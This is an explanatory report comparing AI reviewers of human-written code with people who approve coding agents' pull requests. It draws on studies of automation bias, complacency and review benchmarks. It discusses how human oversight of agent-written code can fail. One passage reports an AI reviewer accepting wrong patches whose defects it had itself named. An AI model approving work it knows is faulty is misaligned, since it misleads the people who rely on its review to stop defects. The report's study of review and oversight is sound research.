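# AI Reviewing Human-Written Code Compared with Humans Reviewing AI-Written Code

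## What are the two arrangements, and what is code review for?

Code review means reading a change to a program before it is added to a team's shared code. For decades, programmers reviewed one another's code. Now programs also check code that people write, and people check code that AI systems write. Researchers have studied each arrangement, but there appear to be no experiments that put both to the same test. Any comparison therefore has to combine separate measurements of how many defects the code contains, how many the reviewer finds, and how many of those findings lead to a repair.

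### One change, two routes

An online shop decides to offer free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. A programmer adds a condition to the file that calculates shipping, but writes "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". The shop will now charge shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros.

The programmer first runs the tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If nobody wrote a test for exactly 50 euros, all the tests pass. The programmer then runs a linter, a program that flags code matching fixed rules about style or common mistakes. It might flag an unused variable, but it doesn't flag "more than", which is valid code. Finally, a security scanner searches for known patterns of vulnerability, often by tracing how data flows through the program. It finds nothing either, because the mistake doesn't create a vulnerability.

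The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase, shown as added and deleted lines. Others can comment on it before someone merges it into the codebase. On many teams, the first comments come from an AI reviewer, a system that uses a language model to review proposed changes. GitHub, the code-hosting company, says its own reviewer, Copilot, usually responds in under 30 seconds. If the pull request's description states the rule, the AI reviewer may well point out the case of exactly 50 euros. The programmer then fixes the condition or dismisses the comment, and the change is merged, often after a colleague has looked at it too.

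On the second route, the programmer writes no code. They describe the free-shipping rule in a sentence or two to a coding agent, an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs tests and opens pull requests from a general instruction. The linter and scanner can still run on the result, though sometimes a person has to start them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that automated workflows do not run by default when its agent submits changes, because they can have access to passwords and other secrets, so someone has to look at the change and press a button. Then a person who did not write the condition reads the new lines, which may contain the same slip, and decides whether to accept them.

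### Who writes, who checks, who decides

In the AI-checks-human arrangement, a person writes the code and software checks it. In the human-checks-AI arrangement, a coding agent writes the code and a person decides whether to accept it. Several common setups fall between the two.

| Arrangement | Who writes | Who checks | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-checks-human | A person | Linter, scanner or AI reviewer | The author or a colleague |
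| Human-checks-AI | A coding agent | A person | A person |
| Bot plus peer | A person | An AI reviewer and a colleague | The colleague |
| Person edits AI code | An agent, then a person | The editor, often a colleague too | The editor or the colleague |
| AI checks AI | A coding agent | An AI reviewer | A person, or software if the team allows it |

The writer and checker trade places between the two main arrangements, but the decision mostly stays with a person, as the last column shows. The checker therefore has less power when it is an AI. The author can ignore an AI reviewer's findings, whereas a human approver's objection can stop the change.

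According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment, approve, or request changes. By default Copilot only comments, and GitHub does not count its review toward the approvals a project requires. A person who requests changes can block the merge until that same person approves. But according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a request for changes is "purely informational" unless the project has a rule that requires reviews, and administrators can merge without an approval anyway. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and someone who assigned a task to Copilot cannot approve what it produced, so GitHub in effect treats that person as an author. Where a project requires approval, a second person therefore has to look at the agent's code.

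Some AI reviewers have begun to make decisions as well as give advice. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot give approvals that count (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Meta has gone further. Its RADAR system reviews changes of low to medium risk and has landed more than 331,000 of them, while people review riskier ones (Houck, *What are code reviews even for?*, 2026).

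Letting software decide whether to accept code, as well as check it, is a bigger step than it may look, because a reviewer can find a fault and still accept the code. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of how AI reviewers handle plausible but wrong patches, reports that Anthropic's Haiku model, at a high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches and had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A person reading those 16 comments could still have stopped the patches.

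In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects by who submitted the code and who commented first. An AI reviewer commented first on a person's code in 55.4% of the conversations, and a person commented first on another person's code in 41.9%. A person commented first on an agent's code in only 2.3%. An AI reviewer did so in 0.3%, and it was nearly always the same agent reviewing its own work. These shares do not describe software in general, because the researchers chose only projects where AI reviewers were already active. They also classified code by the account that submitted it, so a function written by an assistant counts as human-written if a programmer submits it under their own name. The real share of AI-written code is therefore probably higher.

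Some setups blur the roles of writing code, checking it and deciding whether to merge it. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta for changes that agents write under a developer's direction. The system infers what the developer wanted, scores how far the agent's code departs from that, and marks the parts that most need checking. If the signals are good, the developer who asked for the change can vouch for it and merge it without a colleague reading it first.

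### What review between people achieves

Code review began as a formal inspection, which Fagan set out at IBM in 1976. *The End of Code Review* (2026) divides it into six stages: planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. Groups went through the code line by line in long meetings. Most teams have since moved to lighter, tool-based review, such as pull requests, usually with one or two reviewers and no meeting.

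In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% put finding defects first among their reasons for reviewing code. The researchers also sorted 570 review comments by hand. Only 14% were about defects; most of these concerned small logic errors, and five concerned security. The largest group, at 29%, was about improving code that already worked. The second largest was questions and answers about what a change was for.

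*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) examined nine reviews at one software company and 23 by students. The paper calls a defect functional if it may make the system fail when the code runs. The other defects, which later work usually calls maintainability issues, don't affect the program's behaviour but make the code harder to understand or change, or break a standard. Excluding false alarms, 23% of the defects found in the company's reviews were functional, and 15% in the students'. The programmers had already tested the code, so some of the faults that show up when a program runs had been removed before the reviews.

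In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (2014), Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues counted changes rather than review comments, because people can ignore a comment. They classified more than 1,400 changes that programmers made during review in two projects. Functional changes made up 19%, about 25% and 31% of their three samples. The most common change was to the explanatory notes inside the code. The researchers had looked at over 30 projects that claimed to review everything and found only two that did, so the sample leans toward careful teams.

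These studies produced the ratio of roughly 75:25 that papers still quote, including *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026). Newer data from Meta look very different. Maddila and colleagues used a language model to sort by theme a sample of 2,000 human comments that had led to code changes. Correctness and reliability accounted for 44.4%, security for 19.1% and maintainability for 19.2%. Part of the gap may come from the categories, since "correctness and reliability" at Meta includes preventing bugs that have not happened yet. Counting only comments that people acted on cannot explain all of it, because Beller and colleagues also counted only what people changed. The 75:25 ratio is best read as a finding about certain teams before AI tools arrived, and it may not hold everywhere now.

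Maintainability also matters because it affects how long later changes take. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues with two systems that did the same thing, one of them more poorly structured. Adding a feature to the poorly structured system took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer.

Code review also lets developers learn about changes to the system. Bacchelli and Bird watched one developer add a whole mailing list as an optional reviewer just so that the team would know what was about to change. Other developers read reviews to find out which parts of the system a feature touches. Little of this learning shows up in the comments, since a colleague can learn of a change by reading it and then approve it without writing anything. Zhong and colleagues classed only 4–6% of human reviewers' opening comments as passing on knowledge, though on human-written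 code a further 31% asked the author to clarify something.

People disagree about how much of code review to keep. *The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, and it relies on earlier research at Microsoft that found reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. Houck draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. If review was never mainly about bugs, a machine that finds bugs replaces only part of it, and a team may lose its shared knowledge of the code without noticing. Both can be right about the evidence, but they disagree about whether a team still needs people who know the code once agents write most of it.

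### Counting what review catches

A split such as 75:25 describes only what the reviewers found, so determining how many defects they missed requires other measures. Suppose one month's pull requests at the online shop contain 20 defects, and a reviewer, human or machine, files 16 reports. Twelve reports each identify a different real defect, and the other four are false alarms.

- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds: 12 of 20, or 60%.
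- Precision is the share of reports that point to real problems: 12 of 16, or 75%.
- Uptake is the share of correct reports that lead to a change in the code. If the programmers repair 6 of the 12, it is 50%.
- An escaped defect is one that remains after all checks and goes into the shared code. Here there are 14: the 8 that the reviewer missed and the 6 that nobody repaired.

In general, the number of escaped defects equals the number present × (1 − detection rate × uptake), which here is 20 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 14. A higher detection rate therefore does not always mean fewer escaped defects. A reviewer that finds 90% of the defects but gets only a fifth of those repaired removes 18%, while one that finds 40% and can insist on every repair removes 40%. Low precision can also reduce uptake, because people who see many false alarms may stop reading the reports.

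Most of these figures are hard to get from real projects, where nobody knows how many defects there were to begin with. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of Google's Chromium OS, found 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 239 security defects that had escaped review. The detection rate can't be calculated as 516 out of 755, or 68%, because the researchers found the two groups in different ways and the 239 include only defects that somebody noticed later. Uptake is also an imperfect measure, since Zhong and colleagues count a comment as effective if a later edit addresses it and survives into the merged code, whether or not the comment was correct.

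Experimenters get around this by using seeded defects, which are faults they insert themselves so they can count how many each reviewer finds. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) put 48 issues into 12 small programs and had professional developers review them. Without AI, the developers found a median of 50% of the issues in a program. That is a rough baseline for human reviewers, but not a detection rate for bugs, because most of the planted issues concerned maintainability.

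The same experiment shows why counting comments is a poor substitute. Some developers started from a review by GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Their final reviews listed 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 for developers who worked alone. They still found a median of 50% of the planted issues, and two outside developers rated the extra problems GPT-4 had raised as less serious than the planted ones.

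Merge rates, the share of pull requests that a team accepts, are no better. If the shop merges everything that month, its merge rate is 100%, but it has also merged 14 defects. A high rate can mean clean code or a reviewer who approves without reading, and a low one can mean bad code, strict reviewers or a feature that nobody wanted. Speed can also mislead. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that reviews may seem faster with AI simply because more of the findings are about maintainability and fewer are about faulty behaviour, without catching more defects.

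## Why might it matter whether the person or the machine does the checking?

Swapping the writer and the checker changes what the person does all day. A programmer with an AI reviewer still writes the code and decides how to respond to each comment, while one who approves an agent's pull requests reads code that is usually right and looks for mistakes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued since the early 1980s that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation. If that holds for code too, reviewing an AI's code is the harder job for the person. But most of the evidence comes from control rooms, flight simulators and hospitals, where the work differs from approving pull requests.

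### Watching a machine that is usually right

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where a computer had taken over routine control and an operator stayed on to watch it and step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge thought this job was close to impossible, even though it looks easy.

Limited attention is part of the trouble. Experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

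Checking also takes knowledge that the operator may not have. A company installs the computer because it controls the process better than the operator can, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing so. If the computer takes more factors into account, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Skill also fades without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that operators of the time were relying on what they had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would have no such experience. The most successful automated systems may need the most operator training because they give operators the least practice.

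Bainbridge drew on other people's studies, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the idea directly in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people spend four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The participants also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it caught stayed the same for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one. The researchers called this complacency, meaning roughly that people check less because the machine seems to be working well.

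The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the later experiments and also concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A programmer who approves an agent's changes while writing their own code is in much the same position as the people flying the simulator. A programmer who sets aside an hour only for review may be fairly safe from complacency.

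Other evidence suggests that people may check less carefully after a machine even when they have no other tasks. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects, with nothing else to do. Some worked alone, while others believed a robot had already inspected and marked the boards. The robot's marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, compared with 3.3 for people checking after the robot. Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area of it. The researchers suspect that people who followed the robot kept looking but took in less of what they saw. The sample was small, and the researchers call for a larger one. If the result holds, the time a reviewer spends on a pull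 request is a poor measure of how closely they read it.

### Missing a real fault, accepting a false one

Automation bias is the tendency to miss a problem because a machine did not flag it (an error of omission) or to accept a machine's wrong output (an error of commission). At the online shop, a programmer makes an error of omission by assuming that the condition is fine because the AI reviewer posted no comment about an order of exactly 50 euros. If the condition had been correct and the programmer changed it because the AI reviewer called it a bug, that would be an error of commission.

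Software that checks a doctor's prescription closely resembles AI that reviews human-written code. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed for nine invented patients. Each case contained one serious prescribing error. The students missed the error in 49% of cases with no software check, but in only 8% when the software flagged it. When the software gave no warning about the real error and a false warning about a safe medicine, they missed the error in 78% of cases. They also left out the safe medicine in 64% of cases, compared with 7% when there was no software. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system.

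These figures give a rough estimate of the share of errors a checker must flag before it helps. If people miss 8% of the errors it flags and 78% of those it doesn't, it must flag more than about 41% of all errors for them to miss fewer than the 49% they miss without it. A checker that flagged only a third would leave its users worse off than having no checker. That threshold is specific to these students and this software, and it may be too high, because the 78% comes from cases that also included a distracting false alarm.

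When a person reviews AI-written code, they might wrongly accept both the code and what the agent writes about it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, includes an account from an experienced respondent who didn't review carefully because of a confidently worded summary. This is one person's story, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to beginners.

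### From control rooms to pull requests

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that Bainbridge's evidence is industrial and predates modern AI, so it applies to code review only by analogy. The analogy fits some parts of the argument better than others.

Spinellis (2026) points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who don't understand a piece of code usually fail when they try to change it, which exposes their misunderstanding. Someone who only approves an agent's change may not find out, because if the automated tests pass, they can accept the change while wrongly believing they understand it. Psychologists have found that people often overrate how well they can explain the way things work.

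In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found similar complaints in programmers' blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions, and used them to build a theory of how agents change code review. According to the theory, reviewers of AI-written code have to work out why it was written the way it was, because no human formed the intention behind it and there is nobody to ask. The theory also holds that reviewers are less wary of code that looks clean and professional. It summarises what programmers report and argue, and the researchers present it as something to test.

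A colleague who reviews human-written code also has to reconstruct its logic, but the author has already worked through it and can answer questions. When an agent writes the code, it's possible that nobody understands it before the review starts. The approver often knows what the change is for, particularly if they assigned the task. At the shop, they know that orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free, but they don't know how the new lines do this, which an author learns by writing them.

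Machines also don't get tired. A linter applies the same rules to the two-hundredth change of the week as to the first, while Agarwal and colleagues' sources describe people who start skimming as the load grows. But AI reviewers can rely too much on other programs' output. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that false assurances from another program lowered AI models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points.

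People, even experts, search less thoroughly for things they seldom find, though it is less clear yet that rarity matters in code review. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

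The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference between the sessions. However, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an earlier laboratory experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as difficult to mitigate.

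Probably far more than one in a hundred pull requests contain something worth fixing, so most approvers are not in the radiologists' position. Serious security holes are rarer, and an approver might go months without seeing one. If agents make fewer mistakes, approvers will see fewer defects of every kind and may look less hard for them.

There are also good reasons to think that approving code is easier than monitoring a plant. Bainbridge's operator has to act while the process keeps running, and a pilot can't switch off an aircraft in the air, but a pull request does no harm to the shared code until someone merges it. Before then, the approver can run the tests, try the program with an order of exactly 50 euros, ask the agent to split the change into smaller pieces, or reject it. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Agents may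 also be less likely than a steady machine to make people complacent. Some of the programmers in Agarwal and colleagues' sources say they read every line with suspicion because the output varies from run to run. That fits the flight experiment, where people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing.

These advantages depend on approvers having time and using it. If a team's agents open more pull requests than people can read, its approvers are under time pressure again. Tests help only if they cover the right case, and an agent that misreads the free-shipping rule may write a test that repeats the mistake.

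People also have to monitor the machine when AI reviews their code, because the author must judge every comment, and false alarms take attention away from the code. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer help because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload. The author already knows the code when judging a comment, which is an advantage over someone approving AI-written code. Repository records give some measurements of whether authors act on correct comments.

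### A simple model of escaped defects

None of this settles which arrangement lets more defects through, because that also depends on how many there were to begin with. Applying the earlier formula for escaped defects to each arrangement brings these quantities together. Let d_H be the average number of defects in a human-written change before the check, and d_A the number in an AI-written one. The machine's detection rate is r_M, the human approver's is r_H, and u is uptake. The number of escaped defects per change is then:

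- AI-checks-human: d_H(1 − r_M·u)
- Human-checks-AI: d_A(1 − r_H)

The second formula leaves out uptake because an approver can require a fix. This is a simplification, since approvers sometimes notice a defect and approve the code anyway. The model also counts a confusing variable name and a security hole as one defect each, so it works best for one kind of defect at a time.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose human-written changes contain one defect each on average (d_H = 1), the bot finds 40% of them (r_M = 0.4), and authors repair half of what it correctly reports (u = 0.5). The bot then removes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 defects per change, and 0.80 escape. If AI-written changes contain 1.5 defects each, the approver has to bring 1.5(1 − r_H) down to 0.80 to match that, which means catching about 47% of them. The target depends heavily on the quality of the agent's code:

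| Defects per AI-written change (d_A) | Share the approver must catch to match 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or fewer | None |
| 1.0 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 47% |
| 2.0 | 60% |
| 3.0 | 73% |

In the top row, the approver could merge everything unread and still do as well as the author with a bot. In the bottom row, the approver would have to catch nearly three quarters of the defects. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment typically found half of the planted issues, which is just above the 47% mark. But they were reading small programs, and an approver of a large change may not do as well.

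The catch rate that the approver of AI-written code needs also depends on how many of the bot's reports authors act on. If authors repaired every defect the bot correctly reported, only 0.60 defects per change would escape, and the approver would need to catch 60% to match that. But authors may take less care when they expect a bot to check, and if that raised d_H from 1 to 1.25, it would cancel the bot's entire benefit.

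Now suppose that the agents produce more changes but the approvers have no more hours. With 100 changes a month, 1.5 defects in each and a detection rate of 50%, the approvers catch 75 defects and 75 escape. The next month there are 200 changes, so each gets half as much reading time. If detection falls in proportion, to 25%, the approvers again catch 75 defects, but 225 escape. Doubling the number of changes has tripled the number of escaped defects, from 0.75 per change to 1.125. This is a pessimistic case, because approvers may well find more in the first few minutes of reading than in the last few, and detection would then fall by less than half. A bot's detection rate needn't fall with volume, though people might act on a smaller share of its comments if there are too many.

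Better agents could also lower the approver's detection rate, if defects become rare enough that people stop looking hard. If d_A falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and r_H falls from 50% to 30%, escaped defects drop from 0.75 per change to about 0.53. They would have dropped to 0.375 if r_H had stayed at 50%, so inattention cancels 40% of the gain, but the code is still better than before. The improvement would disappear entirely only if the approver stopped finding any defects.

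Many teams have a human colleague review code in addition to the bot, and it then matters whether the two miss the same defects. Suppose 100 human-written changes contain 100 defects in total. The bot reports 40 and the authors repair 20 of those, so 80 remain. A colleague who would find 50 of the original 100 alone then reviews the code and insists that every defect they find is repaired. If the colleague's findings are independent of the bot's, the colleague catches 40 of the 80, leaving 40. If both tend to find the same easy defects, the colleague's 50 could include all 40 that the bot reported. The authors have already repaired 20 of these, so the colleague's review removes only 30 more, leaving 50.

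Those figures hold only if the colleague reads as closely after the bot as they would alone. The students who checked after the robot apparently did not, and they found just over a fifth fewer of the defects it had missed. If the colleague's detection rate fell by the same proportion for all 80 remaining defects, they would catch about 31 instead of 40. That would leave about 49 defects, even if those the bot missed were otherwise no harder than others for the colleague to find.

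## What do linters, scanners and AI reviewers find in human-written code?

Linters and security scanners find the kinds of fault that someone has already described, and little else. AI reviewers can also detect when code doesn't do what its author meant. In tests on real pull requests, they missed most of what human reviewers had pointed out but raised many valid points that the humans hadn't. The newest models do far better on short functions, and in 2026 AI searches found hundreds of security bugs in projects that people had been checking for decades.

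### One function, three tools

Suppose the programmer at the online shop writes this Python function to calculate the cost of shipping an order:

```python
def shipping_cost(db, order_id):
    currency = "EUR"
    query = "SELECT total FROM orders WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'"
    total = db.execute(query).fetchone()[0]
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4.90
```

The function reads the order's total from the database, then returns 0 if shipping is free and 4.90 euros otherwise. It has at least four faults.

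A linter reports the variable `currency` because the function sets it and never uses it. The unused variable does no harm, but the programmer may have forgotten to finish something.

The next line is more serious because it pastes the order number into a database command. If the number comes from the address of a web page, a customer can put their own command there and the database may run it, which is called SQL injection. A data-flow scanner has a list of sources, where outside data enters a program, and a list of sinks, operations that such data can make dangerous. It reports a vulnerability when data can travel from a source to a sink without passing through code that makes it safe. Here it would follow the order number from the web request to `db.execute`. A scanner that examines only this function might report nothing, because it can't trace where the order number came from. Some linters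 have a rule against pasting text into database commands, which needs no tracing but also flags commands that no outsider can influence.

As before, only an AI reviewer that has the shop's rule can catch the mistake in `total > 50`.

If the shop's database stores totals in cents, an order worth 51 cents would ship free. The unit isn't stated in the function, so an AI reviewer would have to open the file that defines the database to find it. A colleague who has worked with the database would probably already know.

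| Fault | Linter | Data-flow scanner | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused variable | Yes | Usually not | Probably |
| SQL injection | Only with a rule for it | Yes, if it can trace the order number to the web request | Probably |
| "More than" 50 | No | No | If it has the shop's rule |
| Total in cents | No | No | If it reads the database definition |

An AI reviewer may also comment that the function crashes when an order doesn't exist. That finding is useful unless the code that calls the function already checks for missing orders, which would make it a false alarm.

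### How an AI reviewer works

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, describe the steps that AI reviewers typically follow once someone opens a pull request:

1. The tool gathers context. It takes the changed lines and the code around them, and often information about the whole project, such as which files depend on which.
2. It gives this material to a language model and asks for possible problems.
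3. Some tools then filter the results, for example by removing likely false alarms or ranking the rest by severity.
4. The tool posts what remains, either as one summary or as comments attached to particular lines.

The tool can miss a defect at any step. If it doesn't fetch the database definition in the first step, the model has little chance of noticing the mistake about cents. A strict filter in the third step removes real findings along with the false ones, while a lax one leaves the author with more to read. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, reports a similar trade-off. Agents that criticised their own first attempt and tried again detected more defects but also produced more noise, especially with a small model.

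Some systems add a scanner's results to the model's context. Liu and Gao tested how models use such results. They wrote a program that analyses C and C++ functions and produces notes, such as whether the code checks a value before using it. Models then audited vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, sometimes with true notes and sometimes with invented ones.

True notes raised the models' accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. False alarms never significantly lowered it. When a note wrongly described a check as missing, the models tended to look for the check and find it, but they were much more likely to accept a note that wrongly described a check as present. So a scanner's statement that something is safe needs more scrutiny than its warnings do.

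Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Verifying each note separately before judging the function recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. For a second, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. In a small preliminary test, Liu and Gao also presented the notes as a checklist. The model judged five or six of 30 pairs correctly, compared with ten when it had no notes, because it declared more functions safe after working through the list. These experiments tested single functions in isolation, so the results may not apply to tools that can read a whole project.

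### How much of what people find do the models find?

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, manually compared human and AI comments on the same code. They started with 739 human comments on pull requests in 40 popular Python and Java projects. Removing those that suggested no improvement, such as thank-yous, left 447 suggestions on 179 pull requests. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo each file that a person had commented on, along with its changes, and asked it to identify any issues.

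The model made the same suggestion as the human reviewer in 45 of the 447 cases, or 10%. In another 58 it flagged the same kind of problem in the same place but was vague or proposed a different fix, which brings the total of full and partial matches to 23%. It did about equally badly on bugs and tidiness. It missed every faulty `if` condition that people had pointed out; the shop's "more than 50" is a mistake of this kind. It still returned "ok" when the researchers used a prompt that directed it to the problem.

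That left 1,189 comments that matched nothing a person had said. The researchers examined 292 of them:

| Verdict | Comments |
|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 |
| Wrong or irrelevant | 68 |
| Too generic to act on | 86 |
| Researchers could not judge | 23 |

The meaningful comments are 39% of the sample, or 43% of those the researchers could judge. If the sample is typical, the 1,189 comments include roughly 470 to 510 useful ones and about 680 that are wrong or generic. By that count, the model made slightly more useful comments than the human reviewers did. But the researchers didn't work on these projects, and they counted a comment as meaningful if a developer should at least consider it. The human reviewers may have noticed some of the same things and decided they weren't worth mentioning.

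Some of the extra comments were clearly useful. One change to Certbot, a program that manages security certificates for websites, shortened two pieces of text if either was over 16,000 characters. The programmer had apparently copied the lines for the first text and forgotten to change one name, so the shortened version of the second overwrote the first. The model caught this mistake, which the human reviewer had missed.

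So little overlap suits a team that uses both a bot and a human reviewer, but it doesn't save time. The model made about seven comments per pull request, and more than half were useless. Someone has to read them all and still do the human review. Crupi and colleagues expected the model to slow reviewing down for this reason, though they thought better code might justify the extra time.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and saw only one file at a time, though the missing context seems to explain less of its low match rate than one might expect. When the researchers added the pull request's description, the other changed files and the files those relied on, the match rate fell from 10% to 4%. The model also approved 56% of the pull requests without comment, up from 4%, although people had found something to improve in all of them. Newer models probably handle long inputs better, so this result shouldn't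 discourage a team from giving a current tool more context.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer tools on a benchmark called c-CRAB. They took human comments on real pull requests and turned each into a test that fails on the original code and passes once someone has addressed the comment. An AI reviewer reviews the pull request without seeing the human comments, and a coding agent then changes the code based on that review. If the test now passes, the reviewer gets credit for that issue. The benchmark has 234 tests from 184 pull requests.

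| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | All tests passed | Tests that run the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% |
| People | 1.3 | 100% | 100% |

Together, the four tools passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. Claude Code did best overall, but it made four times as many comments as Codex. Its lead over Codex and PR-Agent came entirely from tests that inspect the text of the code. On the 42 tests that run the code, each of the three passed 16.

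Tests that inspect the text make up 82% of the benchmark, and they can be unfair to a reviewer that proposes a different solution. In one pull request, a person objected to a 200-character limit and asked for a field type with no limit. Claude Code also flagged the limit but suggested raising it to 400. It failed because the test checked for the human's solution. The human's solution was better here, but other differences may be matters of taste.

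People score 100% automatically, because every test in the benchmark comes from a human reviewer's comment. Suppose a change contains 20 defects. A human reviewer finds ten, and an AI reviewer finds four of those and eight that the person missed. The AI has found 60% of the defects and the person 50%, but a benchmark built from the person's comments would give the AI 40% and the person 100%. An AI reviewer could at best tie on such a benchmark, by finding everything the people found, because its other discoveries wouldn't count.

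Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore examined 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests, judging 77 (84%) useful. That is about twice the rate for GPT-4 Turbo, although different people judged the two sets of comments by different standards. The newer tools probably do produce less noise, but six pull requests are too few to say how much less.

*CR-Bench* avoids the ceiling by using software failures instead of review comments. It has 584 defects, including 174 in a more carefully checked set, and the AI reviewer gets no hint about what is wrong. The comparison may instead favor AI reviewers, because the defects surfaced in published software, so whoever reviewed that code presumably missed them and would score close to zero. A fair comparison would need people and AI reviewers to examine the same fresh code, with defects that neither group had helped to select.

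Other tests from 2026 also found low detection rates on realistic code. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 samples and reports an F1 score of 0.066 on real pull requests. F1 combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls artificial benchmarks "dangerously optimistic". The models found almost none of the performance faults, such as code that queries a database once for every item in a list, and combining several models didn't help. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviews that continue over several rounds of discussion and revision, and found that existing review tools missed most of the defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026) recommends that teams first test AI reviewers on known defects, and use them to assist people rather than replace them.

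### Short functions, explanations and false alarms

The newest models catch almost all bugs in short functions. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an experiment by Jin and Chen in which models read a requirement and a short program, then say whether the program meets the requirement. Six models available in November 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, judged 1,036 Python and Java programs and accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones.

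This doesn't contradict the 20–32% on c-CRAB, because the tasks are so different. The pull requests in c-CRAB change 418 lines on average, and many of the human comments concern design or readability. Each of Farrag's programs is a small, self-contained function with a stated requirement. The problems also come from well-known public collections, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

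False alarms were the larger problem. The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct when Farrag asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when Farrag also asked them to explain the fault and propose a fix. Jin and Chen had found the same pattern with older models, but at much higher average rates, from about 42% to 61%.

Many of these false alarms were real bugs that the benchmark's makers had missed. Farrag checked disputed programs against their written requirements and found defects in 79 that an earlier audit had passed as correct. The last large batch of checks exposed 39 of these programs, and in 29 cases a model that rejected the program had already named the defect. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% when models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

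If an AI reviewer's error rate stays fixed, even at a low level, a larger share of its rejections will be mistaken as the code it reviews gets better. Farrag calculates that if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the models, when asked for explanations and fixes, would catch 9.9 of them and wrongly reject 5.3 correct ones, so about a third of their rejections would be mistaken. If only one program in 100 were buggy, the same rates would produce about six false rejections for each real bug, and roughly 85% of rejections would be mistaken.

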